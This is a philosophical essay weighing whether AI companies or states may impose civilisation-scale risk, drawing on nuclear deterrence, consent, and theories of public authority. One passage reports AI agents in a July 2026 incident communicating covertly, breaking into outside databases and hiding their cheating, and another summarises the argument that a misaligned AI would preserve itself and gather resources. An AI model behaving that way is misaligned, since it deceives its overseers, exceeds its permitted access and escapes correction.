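# Whether it matters if states or private companies impose civilisation-scale risk

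## The comparison between nuclear states and AI companies

A civilisation-scale risk is a chance of killing or disempowering much or all of humanity. Nuclear weapons have posed one since the mid-twentieth century, and many researchers believe the most advanced artificial intelligence now poses another. Frontier AI developers are the organisations that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of them are companies that answer to owners and customers, whereas every nuclear arsenal belongs to a state, and states claim to act for a public. Whether this difference matters morally is a question for the ethics of risk and political philosophy. It is also a practical question for governments, which must decide how much AI development to leave in private hands.

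### The two cases

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. They held an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's summary of its yearly assessment. They had deployed about 4,012 of these with missiles and aircraft, and kept between 2,100 and 2,200 on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. New START, the treaty that limited the American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026.

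Governments defend nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Enemies have a strong reason not to attack a state that can strike back after any attack. The threat works only while enemies believe it, so the policy requires forces that could start a nuclear war, whether by decision or because someone misreads an adversary in a crisis. Nobody knows how likely such a war is. In a survey that Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025) describes, the median expert gave a 5% chance of a nuclear war that kills at least 10 million people by 2045. The median among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate geopolitical forecasts, was 1%. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) uses the same threshold and date, the centenary of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

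Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies drive the development of AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, take this contrast from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, and add that companies racing for advantage may undervalue national interests. The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, gives a two-part argument that AI could be catastrophic. First, a machine could far exceed humans in the abilities that matter for taking control of the world, possibly soon. Second, unless its makers manage to give it goals that match human ones, it may pursue quite different goals, almost any of which would give a capable system reason to preserve itself and gather resources.

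The evidence so far is partial. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* reports that in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, AI agents communicated covertly, broke into outside databases and covered up their cheating. The article questions numerical forecasts of AI catastrophe and finds little sign that the agents acted of their own volition. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that many staff doubt whether the two companies can safely release their strongest internal models. A few days later, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft's AI division all spoke in favour of outside limits on their industry, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, according to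 Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says the median estimate among AI researchers in one survey was about 10%, assuming development continues.

There are reasons to doubt the danger. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* notes that nobody has yet achieved fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors without human help. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the fear of an AI takeover is overblown. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raises the suspicion that the companies may gain from their own warnings. The White House adviser David Sacks makes the accusation directly, calling Anthropic's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules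 that large companies can afford and start-ups cannot. None of this gives a reliable estimate of the risk. But the moral question arises as soon as the danger is more than negligible, and the people who build the technology say that it is.

### Imposed risk and the problem of consent

To impose a risk on people is to expose them to a chance of harm that they have not agreed to bear. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) uses a slightly broader definition, which requires only creating or raising the likelihood of something bad happening to someone else. One of its main examples comes from Chandler, Arizona, where in 2018 some residents threw rocks at the self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One father, whose ten-year-old son had nearly become a casualty, said that he did not want to be the company's "real-world mistake". His wife complained that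 nobody had asked them whether they wanted to take part in the test.

The parents still seem to have had a complaint even though no car hit the boy. Philosophers often make the same point with a case in which a friend plays Russian roulette on you while you sleep, the gun does not fire, and you never find out. Your friend has still wronged you. If that is right, the absence of nuclear war since 1945 does not by itself clear the states that kept the weapons, and an AI company could not clear itself by showing that its model turned out to be harmless. Imposing a risk can wrong someone even if nobody knows the odds. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, counts any realistic, more or less likely possibility of harm as a risk, even when nobody can put a number on it. This matters for AI because estimates of its risks are so poor.

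The natural remedy is to ask people first. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge as it begins to lift and asks his passengers whether to try to jump it. Jumping would save them five minutes, with a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers refuse, but the driver at least asked them, whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the world's eight billion people.

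Asking everyone affected could hardly settle whether a state or a company may impose a civilisation-scale risk. In medicine, informed consent means that a patient can refuse a treatment. Häggström cites the philosopher of risk Sven Ove Hansson on extending this rule to projects that affect many people. If every affected person has a veto, the vetoes together forbid every large project. Any weaker rule would not be informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Even if only one person in a billion would refuse, there would be eight refusals among eight billion people, and one would be enough to stop a project.

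Steigleder meets the same obstacle when he starts from rights. A right against all risk would rule out much of modern technology and ordinary life, including driving. He therefore proposes a weaker right, not to be exposed by others to relevant harm without sufficient reason, and pairs it with a limited right to do things that put others at some risk. This is more workable, but someone still has to judge which reasons are sufficient, and thoughtful people disagree widely. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would not halt AI development if the chance of extinction were below 2%. Häggström declines to name his own limit, but he places it far below the present risk, which he judges to be in double digits. Both men would face the same risk, so no decision can give each of them a level he finds tolerable.

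Some procedure must therefore stand in for consent, such as a vote, an act of a legislature, a treaty or a regulator's decision. Häggström wants democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and in August 2025 he saw nothing of the kind. Even after such an election, the outvoted minority would bear a risk it had refused, so by the definition above the majority would still be imposing that risk on it. The vote could at most justify the imposition. Defenders of states and defenders of companies disagree about whose procedure can justify imposing a risk, and for whom.

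### Carlsmith's claim and what it could mean

In November 2025, when he was leaving the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for a job at Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expressed the common view that "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk". He meant a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and he counted Anthropic among the companies that might impose it. He added in a footnote that ideally no single government or multilateral project would be in that position either, although he was less sure that this was a feasible goal if anyone ever builds superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities.

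People who agree with that sentence may mean different things by it. Some mean that a state has public authority, the standing to decide on behalf of a whole population, and with it legitimacy, the moral right to make and enforce a given kind of decision. On this view, a company lacks both, however careful it is. The view fits John Oberdiek's account of why imposing risk can be wrong. As Maheshwari and Nyholm summarise it, a person who wrongly imposes a risk acts as if he had an authority over other people's lives that in fact belongs to them. A defender of the state can reply that citizens have given some of that authority to their government, but none to a company.

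Others think a state would probably manage the risk better, because it has more patience, tighter security or no customers to win. Evidence could overturn that prediction, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, does not accept it. In a CBS interview that Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes, he worried that a single government could abuse the technology just as easily as a single company could, and he preferred some form of joint governance by democratically elected governments. He has an obvious interest in the answer, but the nuclear record offers some support for his view. Matt Korda, an analyst whom SIPRI quotes, warns that leaders in authoritarian systems may not receive accurate data in a nuclear crisis and may not act rationally. LeCun regards capture and centralised control of AI as the biggest danger, and a state monopoly could well make that danger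 worse.

"State" may also be shorthand for something that good states have. The most likely candidates are the consent of the people at risk and accountability, meaning that others can question, sanction and remove an actor for what it does. Maheshwari and Nyholm support this reading by arguing that an important class of risk impositions is wrong because one party has power over another's safety, can use it at will and faces no penalty for using it. By that measure, a dictator's arsenal is as bad as a company's, and a company under tight public control might do fairly well. Their Arizona example shows that a government's permission is not enough. Arizona had allowed the tests, and its light rules had drawn the companies there. Maheshwari and Nyholm fault both the companies and the officials who approved the tests, because residents had no say with either.

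Carlsmith's footnote fits awkwardly with the claim about standing, because someone who believes governments have special rights would not normally wish that no government were in a position to use them. A person could still hold both views, thinking that states have a better claim than companies but preferring that nobody had to rely on it.

Which reading one accepts affects what one should do. Respondents to the survey that Harvard Kennedy School describes rated a multilateral crisis communication channel as the most promising way to lower the risk of nuclear war. They thought it relatively unimportant to end the US president's sole authority to order a launch. If one cares only about how well the holder manages the danger, that ranking largely settles where to put the effort. But someone who objects to unchecked power over other people's lives has a reason to end sole authority even if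 doing so would not change the chance of war.

### The swap test

A person's reactions to the two real cases cannot show which reading they hold, because the cases differ in the size of the danger as well as in who creates it. Some of the estimates above, taken at face value, imply very different expected death tolls. A 5% chance of a war that kills at least 10 million people, the forecasters' threshold, has an expected toll of at least 500,000, while a 10% chance of killing eight billion has an expected toll of 800 million. A reader who finds AI companies more objectionable than nuclear powers may be responding to that difference, and not at all to the fact that they are companies.

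To test whether the type of actor matters, we can compare a state and a company that impose the same risk. Suppose that a project has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people now alive, which amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Suppose also that the state and the company would run it with the same engineers, safeguards and hoped-for benefits. If the project still seems worse when the company runs it, the size of the risk cannot be the reason. The reason must be some other fact about the company, such as its lack of public authority, the difficulty of holding it to account, or its motive.

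Comparing states and companies at the same level of danger requires holding the total risk fixed. Häggström warns that anyone who tolerates a 2% risk for one AI model has no evident reason to refuse the same risk for the next model, or for a rival's. The risks accumulate, and after 35 releases at 2% each, humanity is more likely to be extinct than alive. If private development means that five firms each take the gamble, and public development means that one agency takes it once, then private development carries more total risk. That may be an excellent reason to prefer the agency, but it concerns the amount of risk rather than who imposes it.

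*AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, an essay in the newsletter of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies, imagines a private company building the atomic bomb. The essay responds to a dispute over how far Anthropic would let the US government use its models for military purposes. The reader takes the role of President Truman in mid-1945, facing an invasion of Japan with projected casualties in the millions. Robert Oppenheimer telephones as head of the McBombalds Corporation, a venture-backed maker of fast food and weapons. The company has just tested an atomic bomb after deciding for itself that the risk of igniting the atmosphere was low enough, a risk that had also worried physicists on the real project. Truman wants to buy two bombs, but the company offers only a demonstration over an uninhabited area or a bomb with a kill switch that disarms it near any population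 centre. The company keeps its own arsenal, for which it can turn the kill switch off, and Oppenheimer assures Truman that he and his fellow executives can be trusted.

Most readers will presumably dislike this arrangement, even though McBombalds is, on its stated terms, more cautious than Truman. If only careful handling mattered, there would be some case for leaving the bombs with the company. The remaining unease suggests that many people also care about standing or accountability, since nobody elected the McBombalds board and the public cannot remove it. But the story changes more than who holds the bombs. The company is also obstructing an elected government in the middle of a war, and readers may mind that more than the private ownership. A cleaner comparison would have McBombalds decide on its own to drop the same two bombs on the same two cities, and then ask whether that would have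 been worse than what Truman did.

The essay concludes that the only choice left is whom to entrust with such weapons, and that for now the answer is America. Obsolete, which is hostile to the whole industry, uses almost the same example, an entrepreneur who gets nuclear weapons first and is merely open to the idea that governments should have a say. It concludes that a democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build the technology at all. An investor's newsletter and one of the industry's critics can share the intuition about the private owner and still draw very different conclusions, because the intuition counts only against the company. It does not establish that a government may run the same risk, and Carlsmith's footnote leaves open that nobody may.

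Another comparison can separate standing from accountability. The risk stays at 1%, but the comparison is between a state whose citizens can remove their government and a dictatorship, whose citizens cannot. If the dictatorship seems no better than McBombalds, then "state" was shorthand for accountability. If the dictatorship still seems to have some claim that the company lacks, the judgement rests on standing.

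People who favour states because they expect them to be safer will object that the test assumes equal danger. They are right, so the test cannot refute their view. In practice the danger depends on who holds the technology, and might be 1% with one holder and 3% with another. The test does show that, on their view, a company would be as acceptable as a state if the danger were truly equal, which some of them will find they do not believe.

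### Authorisation and supply

"Imposing" a risk can refer to two activities that different parties can perform. Authorisation is deciding that a risky activity will go ahead and who will do it, and supply is carrying out an activity that someone else has authorised. In a scene from the film *Oppenheimer* that a16z retells, the physicist tells Truman he feels he has blood on his hands, and Truman answers that the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki care about who dropped the bomb. Oppenheimer had supplied the bomb and Truman had authorised its use. Truman was too quick to excuse Oppenheimer, since a supplier can share the blame for what he knowingly makes possible, but he was right that the decision was his own.

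An ordinary arms manufacturer builds missiles to a government's order, whereas McBombalds authorised its own test and keeps its own stock. Frontier AI developers are more like McBombalds in this respect, because they decide what to train and when. TVW reports that the US government has settled for a voluntary partnership in which developers let intelligence agencies screen models before release. The agencies cannot refuse a release, so their screening is not authorisation. Amodei's proposal of 30 November 2026, that the government should have the power to block training or releases, would move part of the authorisation to the state and leave the supply with the companies. Sharma and Monalisa observe in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* that governments increasingly exercise their authority through systems built by private firms. A state that depends on its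 supplier in this way may find it hard to refuse permission.

Carlsmith's sentence could therefore mean that companies may not authorise such risks, while leaving open whether they may do the work. Whether even that much is right depends on several questions. Can public authority make it permissible to take a risk that a company may not take on its own? Did the nuclear states get that authority from their citizens, even though they ran their weapons programmes in secret? If they did, does it extend to people abroad and people not yet born, who had no vote? Does the pursuit of profit increase the danger, or make the same act morally worse? Who can question, stop and remove the risk-taker? And what changes when a state supervises private developers, or when a state or an international body owns the project?

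## Whether public authority permits what a company may not do

Most people believe that a private group may not start a war, and many believe that a state sometimes may. Feldman (2011), in his Oxford doctoral thesis *War and Privatization*, tries to justify both beliefs. The distinction between authorisation and supply comes from this thesis, and Feldman returned to private war in his book *Privatizing War* (2016). One example in the thesis is a 2004 plot by British and South African entrepreneurs to overthrow the ruler of Equatorial Guinea for oil. The authorities at Harare airport arrested the ringleader, Simon Mann, and seventy others as they prepared to board a plane stocked with weapons. Feldman explains why Mann acted wrongly in terms of risk, so we can ask whether his explanation also applies to a company that trains a dangerous AI model.

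### Five explanations that fall short

Feldman first rejects five familiar reasons for allowing only public bodies to wage war. People give similar reasons when they argue about AI.

Thomas Aquinas thought that a private person may not declare war, since he can take his grievance to his superior's court. The political theorist Simon Caney gives a modern version of this argument. Feldman borrows one reply from the philosopher Cécile Fabre, who points out that such a court is no help to people whose own state attacks them or will not defend them. The argument also doesn't explain why someone who has a court available must use it.

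Caney also argues that reasonable people disagree about when to fight, and that a private war pre-empts any fair way of settling the matter. But reasonable people disagree about religion too, and we do not let the government decide which religion people should follow. So the fact that Aaronson and Häggström would tolerate different risks of extinction does not by itself show that a public body should decide about AI. We need to know how this disagreement differs from one about religion.

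James Pattison, another theorist of war, argues that the laws of war depend on limiting who may fight. Feldman answers that the World Trade Organization helps to regulate trade without a public monopoly on trade. He grants that war might be easier to regulate with fewer belligerents. But a rule that only states whose capitals begin with the letter A may fight would also make regulation easier, and it would leave every other state defenceless. Someone who favours a single public AI project because one project is easier to supervise than five therefore needs a better reason for excluding the other four.

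Pattison also values democratic control. If a private person overrides a public decision about where to build highways, she takes that decision away from the citizens. A private army that fights on its own behalf does not obviously take a decision away from them, because they can still decide whether their state goes to war. Likewise, a company that trains a model does not stop a legislature from deciding whether the government trains one.

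The last of the five concerns distribution. The American military protects Bill Gates and a homeless New Yorker about equally, and a market in protection presumably would not. Feldman replies that the state could provide vouchers for private protection, much like food stamps. A parallel worry is that only the rich will benefit from AI. Subsidies could address that, but they would not settle who is allowed to put everyone in danger.

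### The risk-prevention argument

Feldman's own argument is that a decision must not be made privately if one of the options being considered would expose the fundamental interests of enough people to more than a threshold level of risk. Feldman holds that a private decision to go to war does this, and concludes that war must be publicly authorised.

Fundamental interests are those important enough for rights to protect. Feldman needs only one, physical security, and he defends it with the philosopher Henry Shue's argument that nobody can really enjoy a right to education or free speech while others are free to kill or maim them.

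Feldman then claims that if a private decision would put someone's physical security at more than the threshold risk, that person is entitled, at a minimum, to take part in the decision, in person or through a representative. He agrees that this is too weak when whoever imposes the risk could hold back with little loss. A pedestrian facing a gunman with a partly loaded revolver wants him not to shoot, rather than to be consulted. But Feldman also imagines a German pharmaceutical company whose factories pollute the whole country. If less pollution means less medicine, people's health suffers either way, and a flat right against the pollution could harm the people it is meant to protect. In cases like this, he thinks, people are left with the right to a say.

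Feldman gives three reasons why a company could not weigh everyone's interests by itself. First, companies are unlikely to voluntarily look after the people they affect. Second, people reasonably differ about how much risk is worth bearing for a given benefit, so no expert can determine the right answer for them. Third, people's preferences about risk are unstable. They respond differently to the same risk when it is described as an 80% chance of living than as a 20% chance of dying, so they need to take part in the decision to form a considered view.

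A right to participate does not by itself make a decision public, however many people hold it. Microsoft had more than eight billion shares when Feldman wrote, and everyone who owned one could take part in its decisions, yet it was still a private company. Participation must also be fair, which for a whole population requires equal votes that nobody can sell, probably a secret ballot, and somebody with the power to enforce these rules. Feldman says that a company's decision becomes public once it has all of this. In his argument, a decision can therefore be public without being made by a government, for example when a guerrilla movement consults the people it fights for. A government that consults nobody has the same defect as a private army.

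War meets the test in two ways. It puts people at direct risk when the fighting takes place where they live, and at indirect risk when an attack provokes someone else to strike them. When Al-Qaeda attacked the United States in 2001, it exposed Afghans who had no connection with it to an American invasion. Feldman supposes that an invasion had a 50% chance of happening and would give a particular Afghan a 10% chance of dying. On those assumptions, Al-Qaeda imposed a 5% risk of death on that person. Even if Al-Qaeda's cause had been good and the retaliation unjustified, it would still have had a duty to consult these Afghans, because they might not have thought the cause worth the reprisals.

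Nobody can calculate most of these probabilities, so Feldman adds a precautionary principle, also from Shue. Under this principle, once the probability of a disaster is above some minimum, we should ignore its exact value if three criteria are met. The possible losses must be massive, the mechanism must be well understood and the conditions for it building up, and prevention must not cost too much. Shue had climate change in mind, where greenhouse gases accumulate for decades. Because private armies can arm quickly, Feldman replaces the build-up criterion for war with a requirement that some actors be able to set off the disaster and have shown a desire to do so.

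### A training run under the same test

Feldman gives no number for his threshold, so anyone applying it to AI has to choose one. One possible threshold is that a decision becomes public when it raises the risk of death by at least one in 100,000 for at least a million people. The figures below are illustrative, except that the nuclear row starts from the median expert estimate in the survey on nuclear war.

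| Activity | Each person's risk of death | People at risk | Expected deaths | Whose decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run with a 1% chance of killing everyone | 1 in 100 | 8 billion | 80 million | Public |
| Training run with a 1-in-10,000 chance | 1 in 10,000 | 8 billion | 800,000 | Public |
| Training run with a 1-in-a-million chance | 1 in a million | 8 billion | 8,000 | Private |
| All nuclear arsenals, up to 2045 | at least 1 in 16,000, on average | 8 billion | at least 500,000 | Public |
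| Chemical plant near a city | 1 in 50,000 | 1 million | 20 | Public |

The 1% project from the swap test imposes a risk a thousand times the limit for each person. Someone who thinks that estimate is a hundred times too high should still want the decision in public hands, because the risk would be ten times the limit. A company that owned all the world's nuclear weapons would also exceed the limit, which is the result we should hope for.

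But the table also shows a fault in using a threshold for each person. The chemical plant, with 20 expected deaths, goes to a public body, while a training run with 8,000 expected deaths and a small chance of ending humanity stays with the company, because the threshold doesn't depend on whether everyone would die together. For civilisation-scale risk we would need another limit, on the total loss, or Feldman's precautionary principle.

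That principle fits AI only partly. The losses would certainly be massive, but the mechanism is disputed. Everyone knows how bombs kill people, whereas Häggström and LeCun disagree about whether a very capable system would ever turn against its makers. Feldman's amended condition does not fit at all, since no AI developer wants the catastrophe. Shue's original condition fits better, because it was designed for harm that is a by-product of useful activity, and the capabilities that worry people are building up.

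Whether prevention would cost too much depends on what we want to prevent. Stopping AI development could be very expensive. Moving the decision to a public body would cost much less, although it would cause delay and require paying inspectors. Feldman considers the cost of a public monopoly on war minimal, because the police and intelligence services have to watch for violence anyway. No comparable system for monitoring AI existed when companies began to train these models.

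Unlike a private war, AI is a product with wide benefits, and it may cure diseases. Feldman's argument already allows for benefits, because he built it around a company that makes medicine. Benefits weaken people's claim to be left entirely alone, but not their claim to a say. The benefits of AI are therefore a reason not to ban it, but they do not show that the company should decide. The fact that millions of customers have chosen the product does not show this either, because a market gives more weight to people with more money and none to people who never buy.

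A harder objection is that the test covers too much. Road traffic kills more than one person in 100,000 every year in almost every country, so my threshold would seem to put car-making under public control. To some extent it is already there, since governments set speed limits, crash standards and licensing rules, while manufacturers decide which cars to build and drivers decide where to go. If AI is like this, Feldman's argument supports only general rules with a power to refuse. But a government can correct a bad speed limit after the first deaths, whereas a catastrophe that kills or disempowers most of humanity leaves nobody able to revise the rules. This is a reason to require a decision before each dangerous step.

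A company might accept all this but reply that its own model is safe, or that it has no time to ask. Feldman discusses both replies in the context of war. Some private wars might be small and just, but somebody has to judge which ones are. If the people who want to fight are the judges, the restriction protects no one. Giving a public body the final say already amounts to a public monopoly.

The Warsaw Ghetto is the strongest case for claiming there is no time to ask the people put at risk, because the Nazis were murdering its residents. Feldman argues that even there, fighters had to find out what the other residents wanted if they could, because the reprisals would fall on everyone. He says the insurgents did so. A company that fears a less careful rival will build a dangerous technology first has had years to ask the public, so its claim is much weaker.

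On Feldman's view, then, the 1% project is wrong if a company decides on it alone. It is equally wrong if a dictator does, or an elected government that keeps the risk secret, because his three reasons for participation apply to public decisions as well. The state has an advantage in the swap test only if it gives the people at risk a real say. (Whether that must include foreigners is a separate question.)

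### Why a ban on private risk does not license the state

Suppose everything so far is right, and a company may not decide to run a civilisation-scale risk. As in the McBombalds story, it does not follow that the government may. Yet people who hear that AI is too dangerous for private hands often conclude that the government should build it.

Feldman recognises that his argument does not show that states may fight. A pacifist could accept all of it, have the police suppress every private army, and still hold that the state must never go to war. The equivalent for AI would be a government that forbids companies to build superintelligence and never builds it itself. Feldman therefore adds a separate argument, adapted from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Nozick held that people who forbid others to take risky steps in self-defence must compensate them for the disadvantage. Feldman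 argues that a state that disarms its citizens leaves them open to attack, so it owes them protection, and sometimes it can protect them only by going to war.

This gives the state a limited permission. Feldman allows it to fight when fighting would impose much less risk than holding back, and when the people at risk have had their say and find the risk tolerable. A nuclear arsenal might qualify, because governments do not let citizens keep private armies and some of those citizens have nuclear-armed enemies. But the state owes its citizens protection, not any particular weapon, so it could not defend an arsenal as compensation if the arsenal made them less safe than some alternative would.

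Whether a state that forbids private AI owes its citizens a public substitute depends on what the ban takes from them. At first, they would mostly lose convenience and income. Doing without a better software assistant is not like being disarmed, so the government need not build a dangerous model to compensate them, though it might owe investors some money.

The loss of medical progress is more serious. If the ban delays a cure, people may die who would have lived, and Feldman is willing to treat health as a fundamental interest. But the state could make up for this by funding ordinary medical research or permitting narrower AI systems that carry no comparable danger. The analogy with disarmament is also imperfect here, because disarmament takes away a means of defence that the citizen already had, and nobody has found the cure yet.

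The analogy is closest when another country is building the same technology. A government that forbids its own companies to compete may have removed a protection for its people, and it then has to protect them in some other way. It might use a treaty, better defences or perhaps a public AI project. Suppose that a foreign project carries a 3% chance of killing everyone and a public project at home carries 1%. If the public project makes the foreign one stop, the danger falls from 3% to 1%. If both go ahead and their risks are independent, it rises to almost 4%. The duty to protect citizens could therefore justify the public project only if there were good evidence that it would make the foreign one stop, and it could not justify taking such a risk for economic growth.

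### What public office adds

Feldman derives the state's permission from what it owes to people it has disarmed. Some philosophers think public office more directly changes what a person may do.

Nagel, in *Ruthlessness in Public Life*, distinguishes between moral concern with what will happen and moral concern with what one is doing. Private morality gives a great deal of weight to the second. It forbids us to harm or coerce people even for good ends, and it leaves us free to favour our friends. Public institutions serve large numbers of people and have no private lives to protect, so Nagel thinks they should attend more to results and be more impartial. If a man with an income of $2,000 a year points a gun at a man with $100,000 and takes his wallet, that is robbery. If the government taxes the rich man under threat of prison and spends the money on the poor one, Nagel thinks it acts legitimately.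 He bases the legislature's authority partly on its having to answer to voters and partly on constitutional limits on what it can do to anyone. He does not base it on consent, and calls it "a desperate measure" to say that everyone who votes has agreed to pay.

Nagel's other example, conscription, is closer to our subject. If two people are being robbed, one may not force the other to help fight off the robbers. Yet Nagel thinks a state may sometimes force people to fight and perhaps to die. If that is right, a state may sometimes impose a deadly risk that no company may impose, and the swap test can give different results for two equally dangerous projects.

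The 1% project is not necessarily one of these cases. Nagel insists that some limits apply to officials however good the results, because otherwise large enough interests would justify torture and massacre. He lets states favour their own populations, but there are limits to the harm they may do to everyone else. He also prefers a morality based on what is acceptable to each person over one that adds up gains and losses across people. Conscription can be defended to the conscript on the grounds that he is protecting a group he belongs to. It is much harder to justify to every person on Earth a 1% chance of death for the sake of faster progress, especially to those who will see little of that progress. The project becomes easier to justify as the danger it averts grows, and on this point Nagel and Feldman are quite close.

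Nagel says much of his argument applies in some degree beyond the state, to universities, charities and revolutionary movements. A non-profit AI laboratory might therefore claim that public morality applies to it to a small degree. It would still lack the voters and constitutional limits that help make a legislature legitimate.

The legal scholars Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel think the important thing is in whose name someone acts. *Inherently Public Goods* (Dorfman and Harel, 2024) argues that private entities cannot provide certain goods even in principle, and its main examples are criminal punishment and war. On their account, a public official is someone who defers to the state's judgements. Their earlier article, *The Case Against Privatization*, argued that a mercenary may do exactly what the state orders and still not be carrying out the state's act. In a critical review, *What's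 (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, Volokh (2026) explains that they require the decisions of public institutions to reflect the public's own perspective and to be attributable to the public, so that we can be held responsible for them.

AI research does not look like an inherently public good in this sense. Punishment is supposed to express a community's condemnation, which a private jailer cannot do on its behalf, whereas a drug works equally well whoever discovered it. The choice of how much danger everyone should live with is a better candidate. If a legislature chooses a 1% risk after a proper debate, the citizens have in some sense chosen it for themselves, but a company that chooses the same risk has chosen it for other people, however careful it is. In this version of the swap test, the state does better than the company only as long as officials defer to the public, because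 an official who secretly follows his own opinion acts in the public's name only formally.

Dorfman and Harel also argue more broadly, in *Against Privatization as Such* (2015), that privatizing public functions, even trains and forestry, wears away citizens' sense of shared responsibility. That could be true of AI, but it is an objection to a long-term pattern, so it would not show whether a particular training run was worse because a company ordered it.

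In *The Privatized State*, the political philosopher Chiara Cordelli compares privatisation to a return to the state of nature, the condition that early modern philosophers imagined before there was any government. The argument starts from freedom, which Cordelli defines, in a reply to critics, as not having one's ability to form and pursue aims depend on another's "merely unilateral will". People can lack this freedom even if nobody has reduced their options. Icardi, in a discussion of the book also titled *The Privatized State*, explains that to secure this freedom, rights must come from a democratic process in which everyone has equal authority, so that the result expresses a shared or "omnilateral" will.

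This explains rather well why the sleeping victim of Russian roulette has a complaint even when the gun does not fire. Her life depended on her friend's decision alone. A company or dictator that runs the 1% project puts everyone in her position. A democracy could run the same project without making its own citizens, at least, depend on a merely unilateral will. But Cordelli's test is about who decides, so a majority could pass it and still choose a reckless project.

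Neither book persuades Volokh. He takes what he calls a Lockean perspective, in which the state is one possible instrument for protecting people's rights, and we should choose between public and private providers by asking which does better. He warns against the "Essentialist Fallacy" of comparing an ideal public sector with a merely commercial private one. His example is the Israeli Supreme Court's 2009 decision to strike down a law on private prisons. The court objected to the firms' economic motives, and would have done so even if they had treated prisoners exactly as the state did.

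Arguments about AI often claim that states have a legitimacy that companies lack. The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry* contrasts companies, which compete to make profits, with the state, which "exists to serve all of its people", and concludes that a company as we now think of it cannot have the state's legitimacy. But if every state exists to serve its people, then North Korea does too, and that purpose can hardly be enough to make a state legitimate. The article does limit its point about accountability to democracies, and its argument probably depends mostly on that limit.

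Volokh suggests that critics imagine a clever privatiser who writes a better contract every time they find a fault. We can improve the swap test by imagining that he gives our AI company a board elected by the whole population, with one vote each, open records and a court that can overrule it. If the 1% project now seems no worse than the government's, our objection was to missing safeguards. Feldman would accept this result because he would call such a company's decision public. Dorfman and Harel would want to know whether the board defers to the public's judgement. Someone who still objects must think that formal membership of the state matters in itself, and I cannot see what would support that view.

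Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that one person normally has authority over another if the other would better follow the reasons that already apply to him by obeying than by relying on his own judgement. For example, a patient who knows nothing about drugs does better to follow a pharmacist's instructions. A government can have authority in the same way because it knows more, or because it can coordinate people who would otherwise get in each other's way.

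Raz's basic condition does not mention elections or states, so an AI company with excellent engineers might have more authority on a technical question than a ministry without any. But his theory is about when people should obey, and training a model can put people at risk without requiring them to obey anything. The theory therefore tells us little about whether a state may impose that risk. It is more useful when a government orders companies to stop. Each company has a strong reason not to endanger the public, but may fear that its rivals will continue if it pauses. If the companies would all comply with that reason better by following a common order than by judging for themselves, the order has authority over them.

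### Philosophers who deny the difference

A. John Simmons and Michael Huemer both deny that existing states have the special standing they claim, a position called philosophical anarchism. It does not require anyone to use violence or to stop obeying sensible laws.

Simmons, in *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999), distinguishes a state's being worth having from its having a right to rule a particular person, which defenders of the state often conflate. Even if life would be worse without a state, that does not give it this right, just as being excellent does not give a business a right to my custom. Simmons thinks the person must actually have consented, and very few people have. He would accept that a state may do many useful things, such as preventing murder, but only because anyone might be justified in doing them.

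Huemer, in *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013), uses something very like the swap test. He imagines a vigilante who catches vandals, locks them in his basement, and then demands payment from the neighbours, threatening to lock them up too if they refuse. Almost everyone thinks this is outrageous. Governments do much the same with prisons and taxes, and Huemer sees no adequate reason to judge them differently. He allows coercion in emergencies. If a lifeboat is sinking and the passengers will not bail, someone may force them to, but may do only what is needed to keep the boat afloat.

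If Huemer is right, the swap test always has the same result for the state and the company when everything else is equal. His argument removes the state's privileges without extending them to AI companies. If a private group may not impose a 1% risk of extinction in return for some benefits, a government may not either. Both might be allowed to stop someone else from imposing that risk, as the man in the lifeboat is allowed to make people bail.

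Nagel would reply that taxes differ from the vigilante's demands because an impartial institution collects them under rules that bind it too. That seems right to me about ordinary taxes in a decent state. But this reply defends only institutions that are impartial and answerable, so Huemer is still right that calling an institution a government does not justify what it does. The reply is also much harder to apply to putting everyone's life at risk than to taking part of someone's salary.

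Fabre challenges the state's monopoly on war by appealing to individual rights. Traditional just war theory requires a legitimate authority to declare war, but Parry (2017), in *Legitimate Authority and the Ethics of War*, reports that many of the theorists who have addressed this requirement deeply doubt that it matters morally. Fabre, who shares this doubt, argues that people have rights to defend their lives and basic freedoms, and do not lose them because they lack a state or because their state has failed them. In such cases, she argues, private persons may wage war, provided that their cause is just and the harm is proportionate.

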